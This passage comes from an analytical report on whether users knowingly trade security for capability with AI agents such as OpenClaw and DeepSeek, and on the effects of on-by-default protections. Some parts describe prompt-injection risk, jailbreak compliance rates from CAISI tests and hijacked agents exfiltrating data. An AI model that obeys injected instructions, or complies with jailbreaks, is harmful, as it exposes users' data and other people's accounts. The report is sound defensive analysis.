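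The makers of these agents could learn more about why some users bypass permission prompts by offering them an automatic reviewer that rarely interrupts and watching what they do. Those who only wanted to avoid interruptions should switch to it. Those who keep working without checks either have another safeguard, such as an isolated machine, or want the agent to do things the reviewer would block. In findings published by OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that the company's automatic reviewer stops work for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode, and that soon after its release it accounted for most of the staff's use of the Codex desktop app. But they do not say how many of those users had previously answered prompts and how many had worked with Full Access, so we can't tell how many people gave up unchecked access when the reviewer became available.

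## Two products adopted despite public warnings: OpenClaw and DeepSeek

The AI agent OpenClaw and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek both spread quickly while researchers and governments publicly warned about them. If users knew the dangers and accepted them to get a better tool, these would be large-scale examples of trading security for capability.

Each product carried two risks, and a user could face one without the other. A stranger might reach an OpenClaw user's control panel over the internet, or the agent might misuse the access the user had given it. DeepSeek might store a user's data on its servers in China, or an attacker might hijack the model.

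### OpenClaw's first year

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files and control a web browser. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to November 2025. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later.

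By early February, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which are bookmarks users give to projects they like. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that the project passed 250,000 stars within four months of its launch. By August it had passed 370,000. Giving a star takes almost no effort, so stars measure interest rather than use.

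Some of the earliest warnings came from the project itself. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a copy of the documentation from 25 January, told users that no setup was "perfectly secure". The installer also displayed a warning, and Steinberger wrote that "most non-techies should not install this". The security company Snyk described giving the agent command-line access as "one prompt injection away from disaster". Belgium's cybersecurity centre and China's national computer emergency team issued warnings. In March, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were leaking passwords and keys.

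Zheng and colleagues cite a test in which OpenClaw's built-in defences stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

Meta and other technology companies told staff to keep OpenClaw off work computers. Chinese authorities restricted it in government offices and state-owned companies, while some local governments offered subsidies to businesses building on it. Both policies can make sense for the people who set them. A district that attracts new companies keeps much of the benefit, while those companies and their customers would bear most of the loss from a hijacked agent.

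The company bans show that some employers thought OpenClaw's risk outweighed its benefit on company machines, but not whether employees stopped using it for work or moved it to their own computers.

OpenClaw has also become safer. It now requires a login by default and refuses blank passwords, according to *Network exposure* in its current documentation. People who install it today therefore accept a smaller risk than those who installed it in January.

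### How many installations were exposed

Three security and internet-scanning companies counted the OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Their counts, published within two weeks of one another, ranged from about 21,000 to more than 135,000.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the lowest count of exposed OpenClaw instances. Bitsight researcher João Cruz reported a higher one in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Infosecurity Magazine reported SecurityScorecard's first count in *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and Constantinescu (2026) reported its second in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

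| Company | Date in 2026 | Installations | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels with either of the two older names in the page title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Different installations seen in daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses | Installations identified by page icons, security certificates and domain names |
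| SecurityScorecard | 12 February | More than 135,000 | A running count, with no method given in the news report |

Growth explains part of the difference. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, so a count taken nine days later should be higher.

Bitsight's figure is a total over 13 days, whereas Censys reported a single date. Suppose 10,000 installations were online every day, but 2,000 of them were replaced by new ones each day. A one-day scan would find 10,000, while a count of every different installation over 13 days would reach 34,000. This matters for OpenClaw because many people were trying it out briefly on rented servers.

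The companies also searched in different ways. Censys looked for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it missed control panels with the new name, OpenClaw. Bitsight missed any installation that used a different port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections). Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard's first search, which used page titles, found 24,034 installations. Techzine attributes the later rise to new installations, but SecurityScorecard's other search methods could also have contributed.

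SecurityScorecard's two figures for 9 February differ because one address can host several installations. Its later count is the hardest to interpret. *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. If the dashboard keeps installations that have gone offline, its total will rise even when the number online does not.

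All these figures count control panels that a stranger could find, whether or not the stranger could use them. Censys found that most required an access token, which works like a password. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 installations, 32% of its first count, as open to complete takeover.

Many of the exposed installations were also out of date. An unofficial analysis, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), reports that 78% still had one of the older names, although a release on 29 January had fixed the serious flaws that SecurityScorecard cited. Putting off an update does not give users a more capable agent, so neglect explains that part of the risk better than a trade of security for capability does.

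The counts also cannot show what share of users took the risk. Scans cannot find installations that accept connections only from the computer they run on, so 40,000 exposed installations could be most of the total or a small fraction of it.

### Whether users chose the exposure

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw was exposed from the start or whether users changed a safe setting. Techzine and Constantinescu report that the program listened by default on 0.0.0.0, a setting that accepts connections from every network the computer is on. Ma and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said the same, and they accept the claim. If that were right, people could have exposed their agents just by leaving the settings alone.

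The project's documentation contradicts this for ordinary installations. The January copy gives "loopback" as the default, so only programs on the same computer can connect. The project also told users never to open the control panel to other networks without a login. Censys and a GitLab security advisory covering versions up to early February describe the same default. Cruz's scans had found fewer than 1,000 installations by 27 January, so most of the exposure came after the project documented the safe default, though some people were still installing older versions.

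The default was different for people who used Docker, which runs a program inside an isolated container. OpenClaw's *Networking and storage* explains that the Docker setup script opens the program to connections from outside the container because the owner's browser could not reach it otherwise. According to the unofficial analysis, SecurityScorecard mistook this Docker setting for the general default.

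The Docker setting exposed only some installations to the internet. On a home computer, the router would normally block strangers. On a rented server with a public address, strangers could get through unless a firewall stopped them. OpenClaw's current documentation warns that connections to Docker can bypass some ordinary firewall rules, so a careful user could have turned on a firewall, kept the default settings and still been exposed without knowing it. None of the counts separates Docker from ordinary installations, so nobody can tell how many users this affected.

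Everyone else had to take several steps to expose the program. According to Cruz, the installer asked where OpenClaw should accept connections. A user who wanted to reach it from anywhere might choose the "LAN" option, then open the control panel from another computer and get an error message.

Cruz observed two common ways around the error. One was to turn on the "allowInsecureAuth" setting, which the error message suggested. This removed a check on which device was connecting. The program still required a password or token, but it accepted one as weak as the single letter "a".

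The other was to install a reverse proxy, a program on the same computer that receives requests from the internet and passes them to OpenClaw. OpenClaw treated those requests as local, which could let anyone in without a password. People who did this had chosen remote access, but they may not have realised that it carried this risk.

Both groups could have used the agent from anywhere in a safer way. The documentation recommended an SSH tunnel (an encrypted connection to one's own server) or Tailscale, which creates a private network between a user's devices. Exposing the agent gave them an easier setup, so these users mostly traded security for convenience. The widely reported exposure counts are therefore weak evidence that people will give up security for capability.

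GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take over an OpenClaw installation if the owner clicked a malicious link, even if the owner had kept the safer local-only default. The 29 January release fixed the flaw.

Two other defaults did put users at risk. OpenClaw's release notes, *clawdbot 2026.1.8*, imply that before that version, released in January, the software by default let anyone send the agent private messages. The project's early introduction, published under the name Clawdbot, explains that the owner's commands ran directly on the computer with full access. Full access, unlike an open control panel, is a large part of what made the agent useful.

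### What OpenClaw users wrote about risk

For their September 2026 study, Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April. An AI model selected those in which people described using or trying to use the agent. It then labelled each with the main value at stake, such as autonomy, cost or security, and whether the agent had met it. The final analysis covered 73,093 posts.

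About 72% of these posts were mainly about whether the agent worked, what it could do by itself or what it cost. Posts about what it could access, and who controlled that access, made up about 10%. This is consistent with users caring more about capability than security, but people also write more about problems they face regularly, such as monthly bills, than about a hijack that may never happen or that they may not notice.

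Some users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Another complained that it kept asking permission to do things he had already requested.

Others limited the agent's access before they started. One installed it on a server rented from Amazon so that it could not reach his files, and another used only AI models running on his own equipment for internal material. A third let the agent prepare messages but required a person to approve each one before it went out. These people wanted what OpenClaw could do, but with less risk. Ma and colleagues quote them but do not report how many users took such precautions.

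Their posts suggest that a limited agent can still be useful. The agent met the user's main concern in 76% of the posts about access that described how well a task went, and in 11% of those that described exposure to harm. These are different posts, though, so they do not show how the same task would go with more or less access.

Running OpenClaw on a rented server keeps it away from the files on a home computer but gives its control panel a public address. Cruz identifies rented servers as the most common setting for the exposed installations. A user could have moved OpenClaw to one for safety and then opened it to strangers while trying to connect to it.

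The study is also limited as evidence about trade-offs because the model assigned each post only one main value. If somebody wrote that an agent with access to her email was dangerous but worth it, the model had to label the post as either security or usefulness, so the data did not record the trade-off. The researchers counted posts rather than people, so a few frequent writers could have a large effect.

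*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) analyses a survey of 436 people who had used the agent, covering both its benefits and its risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average scores were 3.90 for intending to continue using it, 3.85 for its advantages over other tools and 3.18 for its risks. On average, they leaned slightly towards agreeing that OpenClaw was risky, but most planned to keep using it.

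Du's statistical model links the perceived advantages to a better attitude, and the perceived risks to distrust. Attitude and distrust then predict whether people intend to continue. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives a rough comparison:

advantages: 0.32 × 0.49 ≈ 0.16

risks: 0.28 × (−0.22) ≈ −0.06

A difference of one standard deviation in perceived advantages was associated with about two and a half times as large a change in intention as a difference of one standard deviation in perceived risk. A standard deviation is a unit for how much answers vary.

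That does not mean the benefits matter two and a half times as much in people's decisions. The survey left out everyone who had read the warnings and never installed OpenClaw, and probably reached few who had tried it and stopped. If risk put those people off, it mattered much more than the survey could measure. The questions on risk also covered wrong results and unexpected problems in general, so a respondent could agree with them without thinking about an attack.

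### How OpenClaw fares on the three-part test

OpenClaw's installer showed a notice about the danger, so its users had more warning than most people who choose an AI tool. But they may not have understood it. Cruz believes most people clicked through the setup without reading, though he did not measure this. Zheng and colleagues argue that security reports are too technical for many users, who may also not know which settings to change or how. Users in that position can read a warning and still lack the specific knowledge they need to knowingly trade security for capability.

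The same problem affects the second condition, that a safer option exists. The insurance developer could probably set up an SSH tunnel in a few minutes, but the tunnel was hardly an option for someone who had never used a command line. That person could still have chosen an ordinary chatbot, which was safer but could not do the same work.

The third condition depends on which risk the user took. People who exposed the control panel could have had the same agent more safely. For those who gave it their email, files and a command line, the risk came from the same access that made the agent capable. The user who wanted to give it a debit card seems to belong to this second group, and would pass the test if he also knew how a hostile message could make the agent spend his money. Some OpenClaw users therefore probably did knowingly trade security for capability, but there is no good way to estimate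 how many.

OpenClaw's rapid growth does not show whether the warnings deterred people, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them. If 500,000 people had considered installing it and the warnings had put off 300,000, the remaining 200,000 would still look like mass adoption despite the warnings. The count would be the same if only 200,000 people had been interested and the warnings had put off none of them.

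The fact that adoption and warnings rose together doesn't show how warnings affected adoption, since researchers have more reason to examine a popular product. To measure the effect, the OpenClaw project could have shown a random half of new users a specific warning, such as "anyone who can email you may be able to run commands on this computer". It could then have compared how many in each half finished the installation and what access they granted.

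### What DeepSeek's adopters wanted

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free app was the most downloaded in Apple's US store. The company also published the model's weights, the files that contain what a model has learned, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run it.

Warnings followed almost immediately. Researchers at the security company Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database that contained users' chats. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months, and Australia, Taiwan and several US states banned it from government devices. Officials were mainly concerned about data reaching a company in China.

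The model's resistance to attack was not officially tested in detail until September 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents using the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in promoting American technology. DeepSeek has since released newer models.

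CAISI also found that the best American models outperformed DeepSeek's on almost every test, so anyone who wanted the most capable model and could pay for it had no reason to accept DeepSeek's weaker security.

Price affected what users gained by choosing DeepSeek. When R1 came out, OpenAI's competing reasoning model, o1, required a subscription of at least $20 a month. For someone who would not pay, DeepSeek's app offered more capability than the free alternatives. Developers could also save money by switching, because DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output and OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. They may have been getting much the same capability for less money, rather than giving up security for more capability.

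By September 2025, the price advantage was less clear. CAISI calculated that a smaller OpenAI model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The increase was from a low base, and one download can serve one hobbyist or a company with thousands of users. In January 2026, Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and linked its spread to free access. This also suggests that price and availability contributed to DeepSeek's adoption.

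Some adopters wanted the weights because they could run the model on their own servers. DeepSeek never receives their data, so they avoided the risk behind most of the government bans rather than accepting it. Microsoft also distinguished between the app and the model when it barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but offered R1 to customers on Microsoft's own servers.

Running DeepSeek on a private server doesn't reduce the risk that CAISI measured, because the model's tendency to follow malicious instructions is in its weights. If the insurance developer ran it on a company server and let it read customers' messages, the messages wouldn't be sent to China, but a malicious one could hijack the agent just as easily, so she would still have to limit the agent's access.

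Most of DeepSeek's early adopters therefore did not knowingly trade security for capability. People who used the app in January 2025 could have known where their data went, but that is mainly a privacy risk. They could not have known how the model would compare in CAISI's test eight months later. Those who built agents on the same models after that test could have known the results, and they had stronger alternatives. If they chose DeepSeek because it was cheap or open, they accepted a security risk for a benefit other than capability.

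The download figures cannot separate these motives, because R1 was capable, cheap and open all at once. OpenAI's release of open-weight models in August 2025 offered a partial comparison. Researchers could ask companies already running DeepSeek privately whether they had tested the OpenAI models, how well each model did on their own tasks, and whether CAISI's results had affected their choice. A company that kept DeepSeek because it did the work better, knowing it was easier to hijack, would be trading security for capability.

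## Optional protections compared with protections on by default

The insurance developer may never find an optional protection, but one that is on by default covers her unless she turns it off. Several large software companies have turned optional protections on by default or made them compulsory, and have published some of the results. Most of these changes concern two-step login, also called two-factor authentication.

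### Login and storage settings before and after

Microsoft has published the longest record of how many users adopt an optional protection. Organisations that use its business accounts set their own login rules, and in 2017 only 0.7% of monthly active users had two-step login. Promotional campaigns made almost no difference. Microsoft made the feature free in 2018, and over the next year the share rose to 1.8%, so price was not the main obstacle.

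In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on two-step login for new organisations, as part of a package called security defaults. More than 80% of them left it on. In 2022 it started extending the package to existing organisations that had never changed their security settings, and more than 94% of those kept it. By 2023, just over 37% of users had two-step login. Security defaults accounted for more than half of that use, and changes in working life during the pandemic also contributed.

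Other companies have published less. Kim (2022) gives Google's results in *Making you safer with 2SV*. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* gives uptake of two-step login before the site required it, and *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) gives uptake afterwards. AWS's *Heads-Up* describes a change to Amazon's storage service, and Cybersecurity Dive reports on Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data.

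| Service | Change | Uptake while optional | Uptake afterwards | Reported change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft business accounts | Two-step login on by default, from 2019 | 1.8% of users | Just over 37% of users in 2023 | 80% fewer compromises than at organisations without the default |
| Google accounts | Two-step login turned on automatically, from 2021 | Not given | More than 150 million people enrolled | 50% fewer compromised accounts |
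| GitHub | Two-step login compulsory for selected contributors, from March 2023 | 16.5% of active users in 2022 | Nearly 95% of those selected | Not given |
| Amazon S3 storage | Block on public access by default, from April 2023 | "Millions of customers" | All new storage areas, unless the owner removes the block | Not given |
| Snowflake | Two-step login on by default for new accounts, from October 2024 | Not given | A "significant increase", with no number | Not given |

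The uptake figures rarely cover the same groups of people. GitHub's 16.5% covers all active users, but its 95% covers only contributors it had ordered to enrol, chosen for their influence on other people's software. Uptake among all active contributors rose by 54%, which would bring it to only about 25% if it started near 16.5%. Microsoft's 94% covers organisations it had picked as a good fit. It passed over those still using older login methods, which the package blocks, and they would probably have refused the package more often.

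The evidence on harm is weaker. Kim reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users", which suggests a comparison over time, but 9to5Google describes a comparison with people who had not enrolled. If Google started with accounts that were already safer, the protection accounts for only part of the difference. Microsoft's 80% figure also compares two groups, organisations with the default and those without it. The second group includes some with outdated login methods and some with stricter rules of their own, so the figure could overstate or understate the effect.

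In 2013, Microsoft began blocking any consumer account older than 60 days until its owner added a second way to prove their identity. Account hacking fell by more than 80%, though other defences may have improved at the same time.

The evidence that two-step login itself works is better. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, examined Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity. Microsoft, which employs the researchers, cites the study as showing that two-step login cuts the risk of a takeover by more than 99%. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked two-step login. Over a quarter of users had it by then, so if it made no difference, about 75% of hacked accounts would have lacked it.

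Amazon S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. These have always been private unless the owner opened them, and in 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks any attempt to open them. AWS (2022) wrote that millions of customers had adopted its recommended settings, but the adoption rate can't be calculated without the total number of customers. In 2023, Amazon turned the block on by default for all new buckets. Its web console already did this, so the change mainly affected buckets that programs create. An owner who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block before opening it, which makes it harder to expose files by accident.

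#### The Snowflake thefts

In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter the databases of more than 100 Snowflake customers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security firm Mandiant found that the affected accounts lacked two-step login and that the passwords still worked, although thieves had stolen some of them as early as November 2020.

Snowflake left two-step login off by default, and each user had to enrol individually. Administrators could not require staff to use it, according to a security executive quoted in ITPro's *With hundreds of Snowflake credentials published on the dark web*.

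Snowflake let administrators require two-step login in July 2024 and turned it on by default for new accounts in October. The company declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used two-step login, but later reported the "significant increase" in the table. Mandiant's findings show how the thieves got in, but nobody knows how many unprotected accounts were not breached, so nobody can calculate how much risk a customer took by leaving the setting off.

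### Defaults in Claude Code and ChatGPT

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise customers and for customers using Claude through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said the delay gave administrators time to review the change, and it planned to switch these customers within about a month.

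On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also start in auto mode on the individual and team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

The customers who had to opt in were those most likely to have security staff who could judge the change. They were also likely to hold a lot of data belonging to other people, so a delay in switching to auto mode could matter more for them if it is safer.

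Auto mode removes work for users, unlike two-step login, which adds it. Anthropic made the change after automatic review caught far more dangerous commands than people did in tests. The company still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

Auto mode also protects users who have granted overly broad permissions. It ignores rules that would let the agent run any code, such as permission to run every Python program, until the user switches to another mode. For the insurance developer who accepted such a rule for her billing tests, the automatic reviewer would again check the commands that rule had allowed, without her having to change her settings.

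People who had already chosen a different mode could keep it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. Those who had made bypass mode their default could keep working without checks. Anthropic's announcement came before the change, so it has no data on how many people refused the offer or whether harm fell afterwards.

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest security setting for ChatGPT, is optional. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for its Enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it in June to personal and small business accounts (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). The setting limits or turns off live web access, Agent Mode, connections to other services, file downloads and the Deep Research tool. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so a hijacked model cannot send data out by requesting an attacker's web address.

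Lockdown Mode protects users by removing capability, and OpenAI describes it as suitable for times when users want to give up some functions for stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that turning on Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's Developer Mode, and vice versa. A user who needs both has to choose, which is unusually close to making the trade that most surveys can only ask about.

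OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many people have turned on Lockdown Mode. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports only how many people can turn it on. Low uptake would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI designed the setting for users such as executives and security teams and says most users do not need it. To learn whether people at high risk give up protection for capability, researchers would need the uptake rate among those people.

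OpenAI says Lockdown Mode also leaves network access in Codex unchanged. The insurance developer could turn it on in ChatGPT to protect her customers' records and still have a coding agent with an open internet connection.

### The argument against relying on choice

The argument against making protections optional has three premises: few people turn on optional protections, those who leave them off are not mainly people at low risk, and other people bear part of the resulting harm. If all three are true, making protections optional leaves many people without protection they should have, and some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

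Few Microsoft and GitHub users turned on two-step login when it was optional. Sandboxes for coding agents may be more popular. Before building a sandbox, Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) surveyed 68 coding-agent users, of whom 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one. He recruited them informally from his professional network, a startup community and his university. A third worked in security, so ordinary developers may use sandboxes less. But 26 of the 68 used Codex, and some of them may not have counted its built-in sandbox.

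Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, so most of the group had not weighed its security benefit against the effort. Only 9, or 13% of the whole sample, said they had compared the two and found the benefit not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 with setting up their tools and logins again, and 7 with sharing files. Network problems can limit what an agent is able to do, for example by keeping it from reaching a test server, while reinstalling tools only takes time. The survey does not show which of these problems made people stop using sandboxes.

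Microsoft's experience also suggests that most people who leave a protection off are not firmly against it. When Microsoft turned on two-step login automatically and let organisations opt out, few did. But people who ignored the setting while it was off may have kept ignoring it once it was on, so the 94% who kept the package did not necessarily approve of it.

People who are required to use a protection do not necessarily choose it elsewhere. In *DuoLungo* (2026), 44 of 57 people whose school required two-step login agreed that it made their accounts safer, but 40 said it had not led them to adopt it for other accounts. However, 38 already used another such system and may have had little left to protect.

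There is less evidence on who goes unprotected. Weinert writes, without giving figures, that organisations without security experts are often the most vulnerable and have the most compromised accounts, and that many do not know the protections exist. At least 79.7% of the accounts used in the Snowflake thefts had an earlier password exposure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. A high share is expected because the thieves worked from stolen passwords, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all unprotected accounts that had been exposed.

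A better reason to accept the premise is that people who have never considered a sandbox cannot have declined one because their risk was low. Some may happen to be at low risk, but not having considered a sandbox doesn't make that likely. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests the same for coding agents, since developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards.

The premise could still be false for Lockdown Mode. If most of the executives and security teams at risk turned it on, the people without it would mainly be those who needed it least, and low overall uptake would not be a concern.

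The best-supported premise is that other people bear part of the harm. One of the Snowflake thefts exposed data on nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers, who had no control over the login rules for AT&T's database. GitHub similarly justifies its requirement by noting that an attacker who takes over a developer's account can put malicious changes into code that many others use. Harm to others matters most as a reason when the user understands the danger. If the insurance developer bore the whole loss herself, refusing a sandbox might be her decision alone, but her customers have not agreed to it.

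That risk to other people varies a great deal, however. A student who runs an agent on a spare laptop with no passwords or private files puts others at far less risk than a developer whose agent has access to a live customer database.

### When a default does harm

Even if all three premises hold, a particular default may not be a good one. The protection's benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks for the people who receive it, and that balance differs between users.

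In an invented example, 1,000 developers use the same agent. For each of 800 developers, a safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 a week, including losses to other people, and costs $10 in effort. The other 200 work on machines with nothing to protect, and the safeguard costs each of them $200 a week because it blocks their work.

If the safeguard is optional and 10% of the first group turn it on, the total gain is $3,200 a week. If it is on by default, and 90% of the first group keep it while the other 200 developers turn it off, the total gain is $28,800 a week. If it is compulsory, the first group gains $32,000 a week but the others lose $40,000, a net loss of $8,000.

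The compulsory rule would do better than the default if the safeguard cost those 200 developers only $10 a week, with a gain of $30,000. Two-step login resembles this case, since it rarely stops anyone from working. A ban on internet access resembles the case where the safeguard costs more, and works better as a default that people can change. But a changeable default can still fail badly if the few people who turn it off have the most dangerous access.

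Strict settings can also push people towards unapproved tools. Suppose a setting cuts the risk by 90% for the four-fifths of staff who accept it, but the other fifth move to personal accounts, where the risk is five times the original. Total risk then rises by 8% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08).

Microsoft's customer retention improved by more than 5% after the 2013 login requirement, which its own teams had feared users would hate. This was partly because people could more easily recover forgotten passwords. GitHub's support requests about two-step login fell by a third after it redesigned the process, even though more people were using it. These results are reasonable evidence against predictions that customers will leave over any added inconvenience. They are weaker evidence about AI tools, because a second login step does not reduce what a service can do after login. None of the companies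 measured how many people moved to less protected services.

A vendor may also profit from the default it sets. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). People who chose auto mode early may already have been more productive, but Anthropic benefits if customers can leave its models running for longer. It has stopped charging individual and team customers for the automatic reviewer, which costs it some revenue but removes one reason to turn the reviewer off.

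This commercial interest affects which protections become defaults, though it does not make the default unsafe. Anthropic turned on a protection that makes its product more useful, while OpenAI left Lockdown Mode off by default, since it makes ChatGPT less useful. Commercial interest would produce that pattern, but so would an honest judgement that most ChatGPT users would lose more from Lockdown Mode than they gained. Outside tests on the same agent before and after a change of default would help to distinguish these explanations.

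### Choosing between remedies

Informing users about risks restricts their choices less than any other remedy. OpenAI now attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to certain features, including network access in Codex. The settings screen explains what will change, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. A developer who reads this and turns on network access knows more about her risk than most people in the surveys. But the label doesn't state how likely harm is, and the online shopping experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggested that better information does not always make people more careful.

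Information also has to reach people who are not looking for it. Microsoft aimed its failed campaigns at administrators, whose job includes security. A label on a settings screen at least appears when the user is deciding, although people may learn to ignore it if they see it often.

Administrators can protect people who never read a label. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and Anthropic lets administrators fix the starting mode or turn auto mode off. OpenAI lets administrators choose which connected apps, and which actions within those apps, remain available in Lockdown Mode. The insurer could keep the one connection its developers need and block the rest, losing less capability than it would under the standard setting.

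But administrators controlled the login rules at the organisations where only 0.7% of users had two-step login. Microsoft says these administrators feared annoying users and lacked money and staff. A small firm may have no administrator, and administrators can't change the settings on employees' personal accounts.

A safe default reaches those small firms, and the maker can reduce disruption by introducing it gradually. When Microsoft introduced a later set of login rules in 2023, it ran them for 90 days in a "report-only" mode, which recorded what the rules would have done without enforcing them. Organisations could then adjust or disable them. An agent maker could run its automatic reviewer in the same way and show each customer which actions it would have blocked. Before deciding whether to refuse the protection, the insurer would learn how much work it would have stopped.

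Compulsory minimums go further than defaults because they also cover people who would turn a protection off, but they can be slow to take effect. Snowflake said it planned to block password-only logins by November 2025, but later moved the final deadline to August 2026 and then, after customers complained of the complexity, to October 2026 (*Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*). A vendor acting alone may hesitate to impose a minimum because customers can leave for a rival with looser rules.

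Legislation can remove that worry by binding all competitors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products with digital elements to reach the market with "a secure by default configuration", as quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025). A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Duties to report security problems began in September 2026, but the act applies in full only from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

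The rule sets a minimum for the default but does not stop users from changing it. It ties the requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, so a lot will depend on what counts as secure for an agent. Anthropic could argue that automatic review is enough, while a regulator might expect a sandbox as well. If the standard is too strict for ordinary work, most users will turn the protection off, and the product will still comply.

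Liability would leave protections optional but change who pays when they fail. If the insurer had to compensate customers for the full loss from a hijacked agent, it would have a reason to require a sandbox even though its developers might prefer to work without one. Deciding who should pay is difficult when more than one party could have prevented some of the losses, as in the Snowflake thefts. Snowflake had left multi-factor authentication off by default and given administrators no way to require it, and some of its customers had kept using passwords that thieves had obtained years earlier.

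The absence of an optional protection does not show whether anyone considered it, but somebody has to turn off a protection that is on by default, and the vendor can record who did so and when. That record would give courts better evidence of responsibility and researchers better evidence of a knowing trade, provided they also asked why the protection was turned off. The reason matters because some organisations replace Microsoft's default package with stricter rules of their own. Weinert tells customers that they can disable the package if they understand and accept the risks, and asks them to explain why.
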